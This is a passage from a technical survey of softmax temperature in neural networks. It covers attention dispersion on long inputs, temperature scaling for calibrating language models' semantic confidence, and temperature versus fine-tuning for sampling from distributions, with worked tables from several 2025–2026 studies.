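1. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set and lie in a bounded region.
2. The layers between the attention layers apply continuous functions to each position, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another one.
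3. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of the values, and an average can't leave the region that its values span.
4. The queries and keys therefore stay in regions that don't depend on n, and so do their dot products.

The lemma then applies to every head that attends to the whole input. For any threshold ε, all of the head's attention weights fall below ε once n exceeds $e^{\delta/T}/\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover heads that attend only to a fixed number of neighbours, heads at T = 0, or alternatives to softmax whose weights need not add to one.

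Dispersion eventually causes wrong answers. For example, a single attention head might have to find the largest number in a list of one 9 and many 3s. As the list grows, the head's output approaches its output for a list of only 3s. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two outputs become identical, and the network must get one of the lists wrong. A deep transformer can preserve the 9 at its own position through a layer with dispersed attention, because each layer adds its result to the existing activations. But to use the 9 in an answer at another position, the transformer needs a head that can still pick out the 9.

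Dispersion in one layer can also cause dispersion in the next. When heads output something close to the overall average, activations at different positions become more alike, which reduces the spread of the next layer's logits.

Training could delay this by increasing the spread of the logits, but the spread is limited by the size of the query and key matrices, and large weights encourage overfitting. A larger spread also hardly lowers the loss once a head gives the right item 95% of the weight on training inputs of 16 items. Lowering T for long inputs increases the spread of the scaled logits without retraining.

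### Adaptive temperature

How low should T go? Veličković and colleagues choose it separately for each softmax, according to the entropy of its weights. They derived the rule from a small trained network whose task was to pick the highest-ranked item in a set:

1. Collect examples in which the right item doesn't have the largest logit. (Where it does, the best temperature is always zero.)
2. For each example, try temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and record the one that gives the right item the most weight.
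3. Fit a polynomial that predicts 1/T from the entropy H of the weights at T = 1.

To see why such examples have a best temperature, suppose the right item among 1,024 has a logit of 5, one wrong item has 5.1, and the rest have 0:

| T | Weight on the right item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 |

Lowering T at first takes weight from the crowd at the bottom, which helps. Lowering it further hands the weight to the wrong item.

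The fitted polynomial was

$$\frac{1}{T} = -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4$$

At inference time, each softmax goes through four steps:

1. Compute the weights at T = 1 and their entropy H.
2. If H is 0.5 or less, the head is already sharp, so keep these weights.
3. Otherwise, get T from the polynomial. If it comes out above 1, use 1, because a higher temperature would spread the weights further.
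4. Compute the weights again at the new T.

Lowering T never raises the entropy, so this rule can sharpen attention but never flatten it. The rule requires a second softmax, but Veličković and colleagues computed the entropy without storing all the weights. They ran this method on inputs of up to 131,072 tokens.

Applying the published polynomial to the head with a spread of 5.69 shows where it helps:

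| Items | Weight at T = 1 | Entropy | T from the rule | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.70 | 2.07 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.22 | 5.91 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 8.00 | 1 | 0.07 |

The polynomial falls below 1 when entropy exceeds about 5.9, so the rule makes no correction for the most dispersed heads, which need it most.

### The gain on max retrieval is small

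Veličković and colleagues tested the rule on the task it came from, called max retrieval. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The network has to name the class of the item with the highest priority, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The network had a single attention head, with small networks before and after it, and it trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs:

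| Items | T = 1 | Adaptive T |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The improvement is statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but it is small. At 1,024 items, where the improvement is largest, the rule recovers only 3.9 of the 44.8 percentage points that the network lost as the sets grew from 16 items. At 16,384 items, the network does little better than guessing with or without the rule.

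### Why zero temperature is no cure

At T = 0 all the weight goes to the item with the largest logit, so there is no dispersion. Large transformers tend to train poorly this way. Training with an ordinary softmax and then switching to T = 0 would avoid that problem, but Veličković and colleagues argue that it would lower accuracy on large inputs, where the wrong item often has the largest logit.

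Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured how often this happens by training 20 networks on max retrieval and examining their logits. Within each class, the logit rose with priority, but each class also had its own offset, equivalent to a few thousandths of the priority range. With 16 items, the highest priority exceeds the second highest by 0.06 on average, so the offsets rarely matter. The average gap shrinks to 0.0002 with 4,096 items, and the offsets then usually determine which item gets the highest logit.

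At T = 0, the networks were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, and a second group of ten, trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, was right on 32.5%. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at that size to within half a percentage point.

This confirms that zero temperature doesn't fix the problem, though it doesn't seem to make it worse at this size either. Both figures are higher than the 22.6% that Veličković and colleagues got at T = 1 and the 24.9% they got with adaptive temperature. The figures come from different training runs, but better training is unlikely to explain the difference, because Mohsenvand's networks did up to 18.5 points worse than the published ones at T = 1.

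When the logits are right, zero temperature works very well. Mohsenvand showed this with the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card, the network had to decide whether any two cards on the table completed a set with it. Six attention layers learned this with 8 cards on the table, which make 28 pairs. Mohsenvand then tested the same weights with 364 cards, which make 66,066 pairs:

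| T, relative to training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% |
| 1/2 | 83.1% |
| 1/4 | 98.7% |
| 1/8 | 99.7% |
| 0 | 99.8% |

Here the pair that completes a set nearly always had the largest logit, and dispersion was the only serious problem.

Mohsenvand also built a new kind of layer for max retrieval, which compares priorities directly and counts how many other items outrank each one. Trained at zero temperature from the start, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items. This result isn't evidence for changing T in an existing transformer, because the architecture is different. A control experiment comes closer to testing that change. It used a network with the same comparisons but a soft count, trained at an ordinary temperature, whose accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand set T = 0 without changing the weights, the network was right on at least 99.96%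 of sets at every size.

### Changed activations, unchanged weights

These temperature changes alter the activations but not the trained weights. Suppose the top item among 1,024 has the value (1, 0) and all the others have (0, 1). With a spread of 5.69, the head outputs (0.22, 0.78) at T = 1 and (0.99, 0.01) at T = 0.5. A linear probe after this layer would receive different inputs at the two temperatures and could make different predictions. By contrast, a temperature applied to a classifier's output doesn't affect a probe on its features.

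Sharpening attention in one layer also changes the logits in every later layer, because those layers compute their queries, keys and values from the changed activations. The model's predictions can change too, and no simple rescaling afterwards can undo these changes.

Changing the temperature at inference time doesn't teach the network anything new. In the first attention layer that uses the new temperature, the keys and values are the same as before, and each head only mixes the values in different proportions. The change therefore can't supply information that is missing from all the values.

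A fixed attention temperature is equivalent to dividing the query matrix by T, much as a temperature on the output is equivalent to dividing the last layer's weights. Adaptive temperature has no such equivalent, because T varies across inputs and positions.

### When fine-tuning is part of the method

Veličković and colleagues also tried their rule with Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which a language model carries out thirty textbook algorithms, such as sorting, on problems written as text. Applying the rule only at inference time did not work well. The rule's polynomial was fitted to a task in which one item should get all the weight, but a number in CLRS-Text often takes up several tokens, so an attention head may need to spread its weight over all of them. Fitting a new polynomial would have required knowing which of the model's many heads should be sharp, and when.

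Instead, they put the adaptive softmax into every attention head and then fine-tuned the model. It did better than a model fine-tuned without the adaptive softmax on nearly all thirty algorithms, especially on larger problems. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, perhaps because their long texts are too long for a polynomial fitted on smaller inputs.

Because this intervention was applied during training, the query and key matrices adjusted to the new softmax, and the two models ended up with different weights. The result shows that a transformer can learn to use adaptive temperature, but not that adding it to an already trained model would work.

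### Lowering the temperature with log n

A simpler approach ignores entropy and ties T to the number of items. Suppose one item leads all the others by a gap Δ. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

To keep this from shrinking, $e^{\Delta/T}$ has to grow as fast as n, so 1/T has to grow like log n. If 1/T = s log n, the weight is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

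It approaches 1 if sΔ is above 1, stays at 1/2 if sΔ equals 1, and shrinks to 0 if sΔ is below 1. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a fixed T.

Mohsenvand tested the rule on a version of the card game SET with logits chosen by hand, so that only dispersion could cause errors. The best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. When the temperature fell with the logarithm of the number of pairs, there were no errors up to 364 cards, the largest table tested.

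Scalable-Softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies the logits by s log n. Each head learns its own s during training, so this isn't purely an inference-time method. The Qwen language models use a purely inference-time method that multiplies the logits by log n divided by the log of the training length when the input exceeds that length. With a training length of 8,192 tokens, T is 0.93 at 16,384 tokens and 0.87 at 32,768.

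*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for tables of data that relies on learned scaling. The model reads a whole labelled table as its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training, so n is the number of labelled rows. It scales each entry of a query by a learned function of log n, and multiplies that scale by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the query itself.

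To test it, Qu and colleagues gave the model a single example of one class and up to 15,000 examples of other classes, then asked it to classify points close to the single example. A version without scaling lost accuracy as the number of other examples grew, and Scalable-Softmax failed at the largest sizes. The version that also uses the query stayed at 100% accuracy, even though it was trained only on tables of 1,024 rows.

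### Which power of log n?

Other researchers have arrived at different rules. In theories that assume normally distributed logits, 1/T grows like the square root of log n. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, scales both queries and keys with log n, so 1/T grows like (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) showed that each rule can be right, depending on how the logits are distributed.

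Let N(t) be the number of items whose logits are within t of the top one, including the top item itself. Define

$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

An item at distance t below the top contributes $e^{-t/T}$ to the denominator of the softmax, relative to the top item's 1. By the definition of Λ, there are at most $e^{\Lambda t}$ items within that distance. If 1/T is much larger than Λ, the contributions shrink faster than the number of items grows, and the top item gets nearly all the weight. If 1/T is much smaller than Λ, the items within some distance of the top together far outweigh the top item, and the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. Hayase and Karakida prove both statements in the limit of large n. To avoid both extremes, 1/T has to grow at the same rate as Λ.

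If one item leads all the others by a fixed gap Δ, then N jumps from 1 to n at t = Δ, and Λ = (log n)/Δ, which is the log n rule. For a gap of 5.69, the rule gives T = 0.82 at 1,024 items and 0.59 at 16,384, and the top item gets half the weight at both sizes.

With independent, normally distributed logits, the largest of n logits exceeds the average by an amount that grows like the square root of log n. This growth provides part of the sharpening, so 1/T needs to grow only like the square root of log n. If longer inputs instead add logits closer and closer to the largest, the gap between them shrinks and 1/T has to grow faster than log n. If that gap shrinks like 1/log n, 1/T has to grow like (log n)².

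Hayase and Karakida compared the power predicted from a model's attention logits with the power that worked best. For Qwen-7B-Chat, they varied the power at inference time and measured how well the model predicted books and mathematical papers longer than its training length. They also trained a small GPT with a separate learnable temperature for each position up to 1,024, then fitted a power of log n to the result:

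| Model | Best power | Power predicted from logits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Small GPT, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The predictions are rough, but they always fall on the correct side of 1. So Qwen's rule, with a power of 1, sharpened attention too little. But the difference in temperature is modest. At 32,768 tokens, a power of 2 gives T = 0.75 instead of 0.87. The theory also takes the logits as given, so one has to measure them before using it to choose a power for a new model.

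### Searching a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied dispersion on a practical task. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the code of the document that answers the question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on real web search questions with collections of up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens.

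They also measured how much of the output of one attention layer came from the right document. The layer was the one at which the model settles on the first digit of its answer. The table includes a version of the model with Scalable-Softmax:

| Documents | Correct, ordinary softmax | Right document's share of the layer's output | Correct, Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 95.5% |
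| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 | 74.5% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 49.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | about 17% |

The overall size of the layer's output fell by only 36% from the smallest collection to the largest. Later layers therefore received activations of nearly the usual size, but almost entirely from the wrong documents.

The log n scaling helped much more here than adaptive temperature did on max retrieval, perhaps because the model trained with it. But with 10,000 documents, the right one still received only 1.9% of the attention in that layer, up from 0.18%.

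A lower temperature could not have fixed every error, because the logits were often wrong too. With 500 documents, at least one head in the layer gave the right document the largest logit for 98% of questions. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000. Mohsenvand found the same problem in max retrieval, and here it occurs in a language model with real text.

Reducing n is an alternative to reducing T. Gollapudi and colleagues had the model score all the documents partway through its layers and pass only the best 256 to the later layers. This gave 18.8% at 10,000 documents without changing the temperature, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model of the same size. On a separate test with short biographies, Scalable-Softmax alone found a right document for 1.3% of questions at 10,000 documents, and adding the shortlist raised this to 13.5%.

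### Rescaling the output of attention

Another approach leaves the attention weights dispersed and rescales the result. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi et al., 2026) studies a task in which a model sees a list of tokens without repeats and must give equal probability to every token that isn't in the list. A single attention head can solve it by weighting all the listed tokens equally and having each one lower its own logit in the output. With n tokens in the list, each weight is 1/n, so as the list grows, each token lowers its logit by less and the output separates listed from unlisted tokens less sharply.

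In this case the signal has only shrunk, so normalisation, which divides a vector by its own size, can restore it. Zsámboki and colleagues trained many small transformers with normalisation in different places, and those that normalised after attention generally performed better on long lists. Normalising after attention also generally helped with max retrieval, and it helped more on larger sets. On some other tasks, normalisation made little difference.

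Normalisation helps only if the distractors' values roughly cancel out instead of replacing the signal. In the document search, the attention output kept most of its size while its contents changed, so dividing by that size would have recovered very little. A network has to learn to make the distractors' values cancel, so normalisation, like Scalable-Softmax, is a change to make before training.

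### When attention should be flatter

Longer inputs call for sharper attention, but other changes in the input can call for the opposite. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, studied models that infer a rule from examples in their input. They used linear regression and a simplified softmax, which allowed them to calculate the expected squared error after a change in the data. As a function of T it has the form

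$$\text{error} = \frac{a}{T^2} - \frac{b}{T} + c$$

which is lowest at T = 2a/b when a and b are positive. Noise in the examples' labels increases a but not b, so noisier examples call for a higher temperature. A larger number of examples reduces a, and so lowers the best temperature.

Demir and Doğan also report that adjusting the attention temperature at inference time, with the weights fixed, improved question answering by GPT-2 and Llama2-7B when some of the examples in the prompt were noisy. But calculating the best T from the formula requires knowing how the new data differ from the training data. An engineer who doesn't know this has to test values of T on labelled examples.

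## Calibrating the confidence of language models

A language model ends in a softmax over tokens. As in an image classifier, dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change the features the model computes from the preceding text. But most answers take several tokens, and the same answer can be worded in many ways, so no single softmax output is the model's confidence in its answer.

### Next tokens and whole answers

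Next-token calibration treats each position in a text as a classification problem, with the vocabulary as the classes. If a model is calibrated in this sense, 30% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be the next token.

If a model is semantically calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, where confidence applies to an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. A model asked for the capital of Australia might begin its answer with "Canberra", or with "The", as in "The city of Canberra". A low probability for "Canberra" as the first token may therefore reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the city.

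In multiple-choice tests the difference nearly disappears, because the answer is a single token, such as A, B, C or D. Researchers apply a softmax to the logits of those four tokens and treat the model as an ordinary classifier.

### Confidence from sampled answers

For free-form answers, a common procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Have a second model compare the answers in pairs, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
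3. Take the share of answers in a group as the confidence in its meaning.

If six of the ten answers name Canberra in some form, the confidence in Canberra is 0.6. With ten samples, chance typically moves such a share by about 0.15. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that calibration improved with more samples, but most of the gain came from the first ten or so. They also checked the grouping on 100 questions and found it right for 94. In most of the errors, the second model had put refusals to answer in separate groups because their wordings differed.

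A variant gives more weight to answers that the model finds more likely:

$$\text{confidence}(C) = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} p(y)^{1/|y|}}{\sum_{\text{all } y} p(y)^{1/|y|}}$$

Here C is a group of answers, p(y) is the product of the token probabilities in answer y, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. Without the exponent, long answers would get almost no weight.

Temperature enters in the first step, because the software divides the logits by T before it draws each token. (It also changes p(y), if the software computes that at the same temperature.) The effect on the groups can be surprising. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sydney" with probability 0.4, "Canberra" with 0.3 and "The" with 0.3, and always continues the last as "The city of Canberra":

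| T | Sydney | Canberra, both wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Below T ≈ 0.42, Sydney becomes the most common answer because the probability of Canberra is split between two wordings. When answers are grouped by meaning, changing the temperature can change which answer is most probable, and raising it can make the top answer more probable. Neither can happen to the classes in a single softmax.

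### What training does to calibration

Pretraining minimises the NLL of the next token, which encourages calibration. If dividing the logits by 1.2 lowered the loss, training could achieve the same reduction by dividing the last layer's weights by 1.2. A fully trained model should therefore have a best temperature close to 1 on text like its training data. This argument doesn't hold for image classifiers because they see the same images many times and overfit them, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only a few times.

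Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument from tokens to the meanings of answers in 2025. If moving probability from one answer to another would lower the loss, training should make that change, provided that the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. They found that pretrained models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers to questions. Reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, both broke this calibration. Their condition explains the effect of reasoning, because a model can't easily predict which answer it will give to a mathematics problem before working through it.

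Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards certainty rather than calibration when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely to be right and another 40%. The expected NLL is lowest if the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that samples its answers with these probabilities gets an average reward of 0.52, while a model that always gives the first answer gets 0.60.

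OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured ECEs between 0.06 and 0.34 in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They didn't test the pretrained versions of these models, so their figures show how large the calibration error can be but not how much of it came from later training.

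### One temperature for semantic confidence

If later training makes a model overconfident, a temperature above 1 might partly correct this. Lamb and colleagues tested the idea on three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA) and real search queries (Natural Questions) without a reference text, and questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD).

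For each dataset, Lamb and colleagues fitted a temperature on the tokens of about 60,000 reference answers. They used either the NLL or a variant that raises the entropy wherever the model's top token is wrong, and chose between fits by the Brier score of the resulting semantic confidence on 2,000 other questions. They compared the result with four alternatives:

- Fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1, which earlier work on semantic uncertainty had used.
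- A version of Platt scaling with a separate multiplier and constant for every token in the vocabulary.
- Adaptive temperature scaling, a 2024 method by Johnathan Xie and colleagues in which a small transformer reads the model's features and predicts a different temperature at each position.

The table shows calibration error when confidence is the share of ten samples. The measure is a version of ECE with the same number of questions in each bin. For the fixed temperatures, the table gives the worse and the better of the two results.

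| Data and model | Fitted T | Fixed T, worse / better | Fitted T, error | Platt | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 1.26 | 0.184 / 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 1.80 | 0.308 / 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral | 1.18 | 0.175 / 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 2.00 | 0.356 / 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 2.41 | 0.487 / 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
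| Natural Questions, Ministral | 1.70 | 0.300 / 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 1.38 | 0.047 / 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 1.75 | 0.051 / 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| SQuAD, Ministral | 1.09 | 0.081 / 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

When the models answered from memory, the fitted temperature had the lowest error in five of the six cases and nearly tied in the sixth. On SQuAD, where the models were right about 95% of the time, there was little to correct, and the fitted temperature gave slightly worse calibration than either fixed temperature. Lamb and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that temperature scaling consistently improves semantic calibration.

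On SQuAD, the fitted temperature still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen, the AUROC of the same confidence rose from 0.62 at the better fixed temperature to 0.73 at the fitted one. This is probably because all ten samples often agree at a low temperature, whether they are right or wrong, so many questions tie at a confidence of 1, and more varied samples break these ties.

Using temperature to calibrate a language model's semantic confidence takes more computation than calibrating an image classifier. Fitting a temperature on reference answers requires only stored logits, but checking its effect on semantic confidence requires new samples at every temperature, because changing the temperature changes which answers the model gives.

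### Temperatures for each token or each task

A single temperature beat adaptive temperature scaling, which uses a transformer to choose a temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The adaptive method often reached a training loss near zero and still gave worse semantic confidence. Articles, punctuation and other filler make up much of any answer, and a flexible method can lower its loss by adjusting their probabilities, which reveal little about whether the answer is right, while a single temperature can't treat filler separately.

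Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for Platt scaling. It could explain the results for Ministral, where Platt scaling's errors were clearly higher than those at the better fixed temperature. But for Llama and Qwen the errors were almost the same (0.170 and 0.165 for Qwen on TriviaQA, for example), and overfitting should have made a larger difference. Lamb and colleagues trained Platt scaling with a learning rate ten times lower than the one for the single temperature, so for these two models its parameters may have hardly moved from their starting values. Platt scaling might do better with longer training or a penalty like the one that made matrix scaling work for classifiers.

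Thermometer, a 2024 method by Maohao Shen and colleagues, predicts one temperature per task. The researchers train a small network on several labelled tasks, with the language model's features as input. For a new task, the network predicts the temperature from unlabelled questions. The new task therefore needs no labels, but the method can only work if the task's features indicate how overconfident the model will be. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that, without some assumption about how labels relate to inputs, no method that has only unlabelled data from a new task can guarantee calibration on that task.

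### Moving a temperature to another task

Lamb and colleagues' results suggest that a language model has no single right temperature. Llama needed a temperature of 1.26 for trivia and 2.00 for search queries, although both are short factual questions. This is a larger problem for language models than for a classifier of animal photographs, because a chatbot gets questions of every kind while the classifier may do only one job.

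Jin and colleagues tested a harder transfer. They fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written answers, and measured the ECE on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. For comparison, they also fitted one on multiple-choice questions of the same kind:

| Model | No scaling | T from Alpaca | T from multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
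| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature from Alpaca made calibration worse for two models and better for two. Some of the failure may come from the change in format, since the probabilities of words in a paragraph behave differently from those of four option letters. The last column shows that a single temperature was enough here, as it was for the graph networks, but it was hard to find without suitable labels.

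The same problem affects language models that judge other models' answers. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, 13 judges stated the probability that an answer was right, on eight tasks that included mathematics, code and summaries. Dividing the log-odds of such stated probabilities by a temperature can correct them too. With T = 3, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.73.

In the main experiment, the judges' stated probabilities needed correcting, since their squared difference from the outcomes averaged 0.41 and always stating 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Refitting a temperature on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. This comparison changes both the method and the data, so it doesn't show how a temperature fitted on the old task would have done. Each transfer also had only 24 test answers, and most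 of the judges were small, with at most nine billion parameters.

The accuracy gap between two tasks correlated only weakly with the error after transferring a correction from one to the other (0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), so a change in accuracy is not a reliable warning that an old correction no longer works. For example, suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the other half. These probabilities are correct on the old task, but on the new one 75% of the first half and 25% of the second are right. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, yet every probability on the new task is off by 0.5. No positive temperature can fix this, because that would require swapping which half gets the higher probability.

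### Training the weights along with the temperatures

Jin and colleagues change the model so that it needs less correction, rather than looking for a temperature that suits every task. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and added constant, as in vector scaling. It jointly optimises the model's weights to minimise the NLL on the training answers, given the current multipliers and constants, and the multipliers and constants to maximise the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which don't need labels.

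Maximising entropy alone would make every answer equally likely. The first problem prevents this by requiring the weights to keep fitting the training answers. An exact solution requires tracking how the best weights change with each multiplier, which involves second derivatives for billions of weights. Jin and colleagues approximate the solution with a few ordinary training steps.

CALM is no longer a correction applied after training. It adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, so the features can change, and so can the answers:

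| Model | ECE, trained on Alpaca | Change in accuracy (points) | ECE, trained on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.105 | −2.4 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.038 | +0.3 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.088 | −0.8 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.082 | −8.2 | 0.253 |

After training on Alpaca, CALM calibrated three of the four models better than a temperature fitted on Alpaca did. But a temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions calibrated all four models better than both versions of CALM, without changing any answers.

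Surprisingly, Mistral was better calibrated after training on the wrong kind of data than on the right kind. This may be partly because CALM optimizes for high entropy, not for agreement between confidence and accuracy, so it can lower confidence too far. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied more between training runs than those for the other two models.

The link between the two problems matters. When Jin and colleagues alternated between the problems without the link, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 25.8%, about what guessing would give. Replacing the separate multipliers and constants with a single learned temperature raised Mistral's ECE from 0.08 to 0.31.

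They also trained models on one set of free-form questions and tested them on another. CALM lowered the average semantic ECE from 0.085 to 0.067, while the other training methods raised it. The main comparison for this experiment leaves out temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether changing the weights was necessary.

### When no temperature is good enough

Users sometimes ask a model to sample from a distribution, for example by requesting a random number from a bell curve or the name of a random city. The model is then calibrated if its answers over many requests come out in the right proportions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) compares temperature with fine-tuning on this task.

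Researchers fine-tuned 12 models on requests to draw numbers from 24 families of distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. They trained with two kinds of targets. For soft targets, they calculated the probability of every possible next token after each partly written number and trained the model to match those probabilities. Hard targets were numbers drawn from the requested distribution.

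For the temperature baseline, Baldelli and colleagues sampled from the original models at seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5. They then picked the best one for each prompt after seeing the results, which no real user could do. The table shows the average distance between the sorted samples and where they should have fallen, as a fraction of the width of the middle 90% of the requested distribution:

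| Model | Original, T = 1 | Original, best T per prompt | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.112 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.590 | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |

(The column for the best temperature is a median over prompts and the others are medians over families, so small differences mean little.)

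Even the best temperature, chosen with hindsight, did worse than both kinds of fine-tuning on ten of the 12 models. The exceptions, in the last two rows, were the smallest Qwen and the smallest Gemma model. The comparison also favors adjusting the temperature, because it counts only samples that are valid numbers. The best temperature was most often 3, and at that temperature no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time.

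A simple case shows what goes wrong. Ask a model to roll a fair die, and suppose it gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five numbers 0.02. Another 100,000 tokens, all of them invalid, share a probability of 0.00001:

| T | "4" | The other five numbers | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

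A fair die would give "4" a probability of 0.17 and the other five numbers a combined 0.83. Raising T makes the probabilities of the valid numbers more even, but it also raises the probability of every invalid token, and there are so many of these that together they get most of the probability before the valid numbers become equally likely. Even at T = 3, "4" is about 3.6 times as likely as any other number.

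At each position, temperature can only flatten or sharpen the model's existing distribution. If a user asks for rolls of a loaded die that lands on 1 half the time, and the model gives 4 a higher probability than 1, no temperature will make 1 the more common result. Changing the temperature is often enough to correct overconfidence, where the options are mostly in the right order but the gaps between them are too large. It can't reorder the options or teach the model which outputs are valid. Fine-tuning can do both, because it changes the logits separately for each request.

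A random number generator would use less compute and be more exact for dice rolls and draws from a bell curve. Fine-tuning is more useful when nobody can list the valid answers in advance, and some of the benefit carried over to such requests. Baldelli and colleagues asked for a random city, food, animal and so on, 100 times each. Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% after fine-tuning with soft targets, and to 36% with hard targets.

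The change in the weights also had a side effect: the 12 models' average score on a test of school arithmetic fell from 0.49 to 0.32 with soft targets and to 0.41 with hard ones. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop. Under a more lenient marking scheme, its accuracy fell from 62% to 2% with soft targets and 3% with hard ones. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without any reasoning made the models reason less.

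## Sharpening the text a language model generates

People who set a chatbot's temperature usually care more about the text than about calibrated confidence. They choose a low T for reliable answers and a high T for variety. The software applies T to one token at a time, so whole texts don't always respond to it as a single softmax does, though both choices assume they do.

### One token at a time, or whole texts at once

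Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation. B has three, all equally likely, so each text that starts with B has a probability of 0.2. The most likely text therefore starts with A, even though B is the more likely first token.

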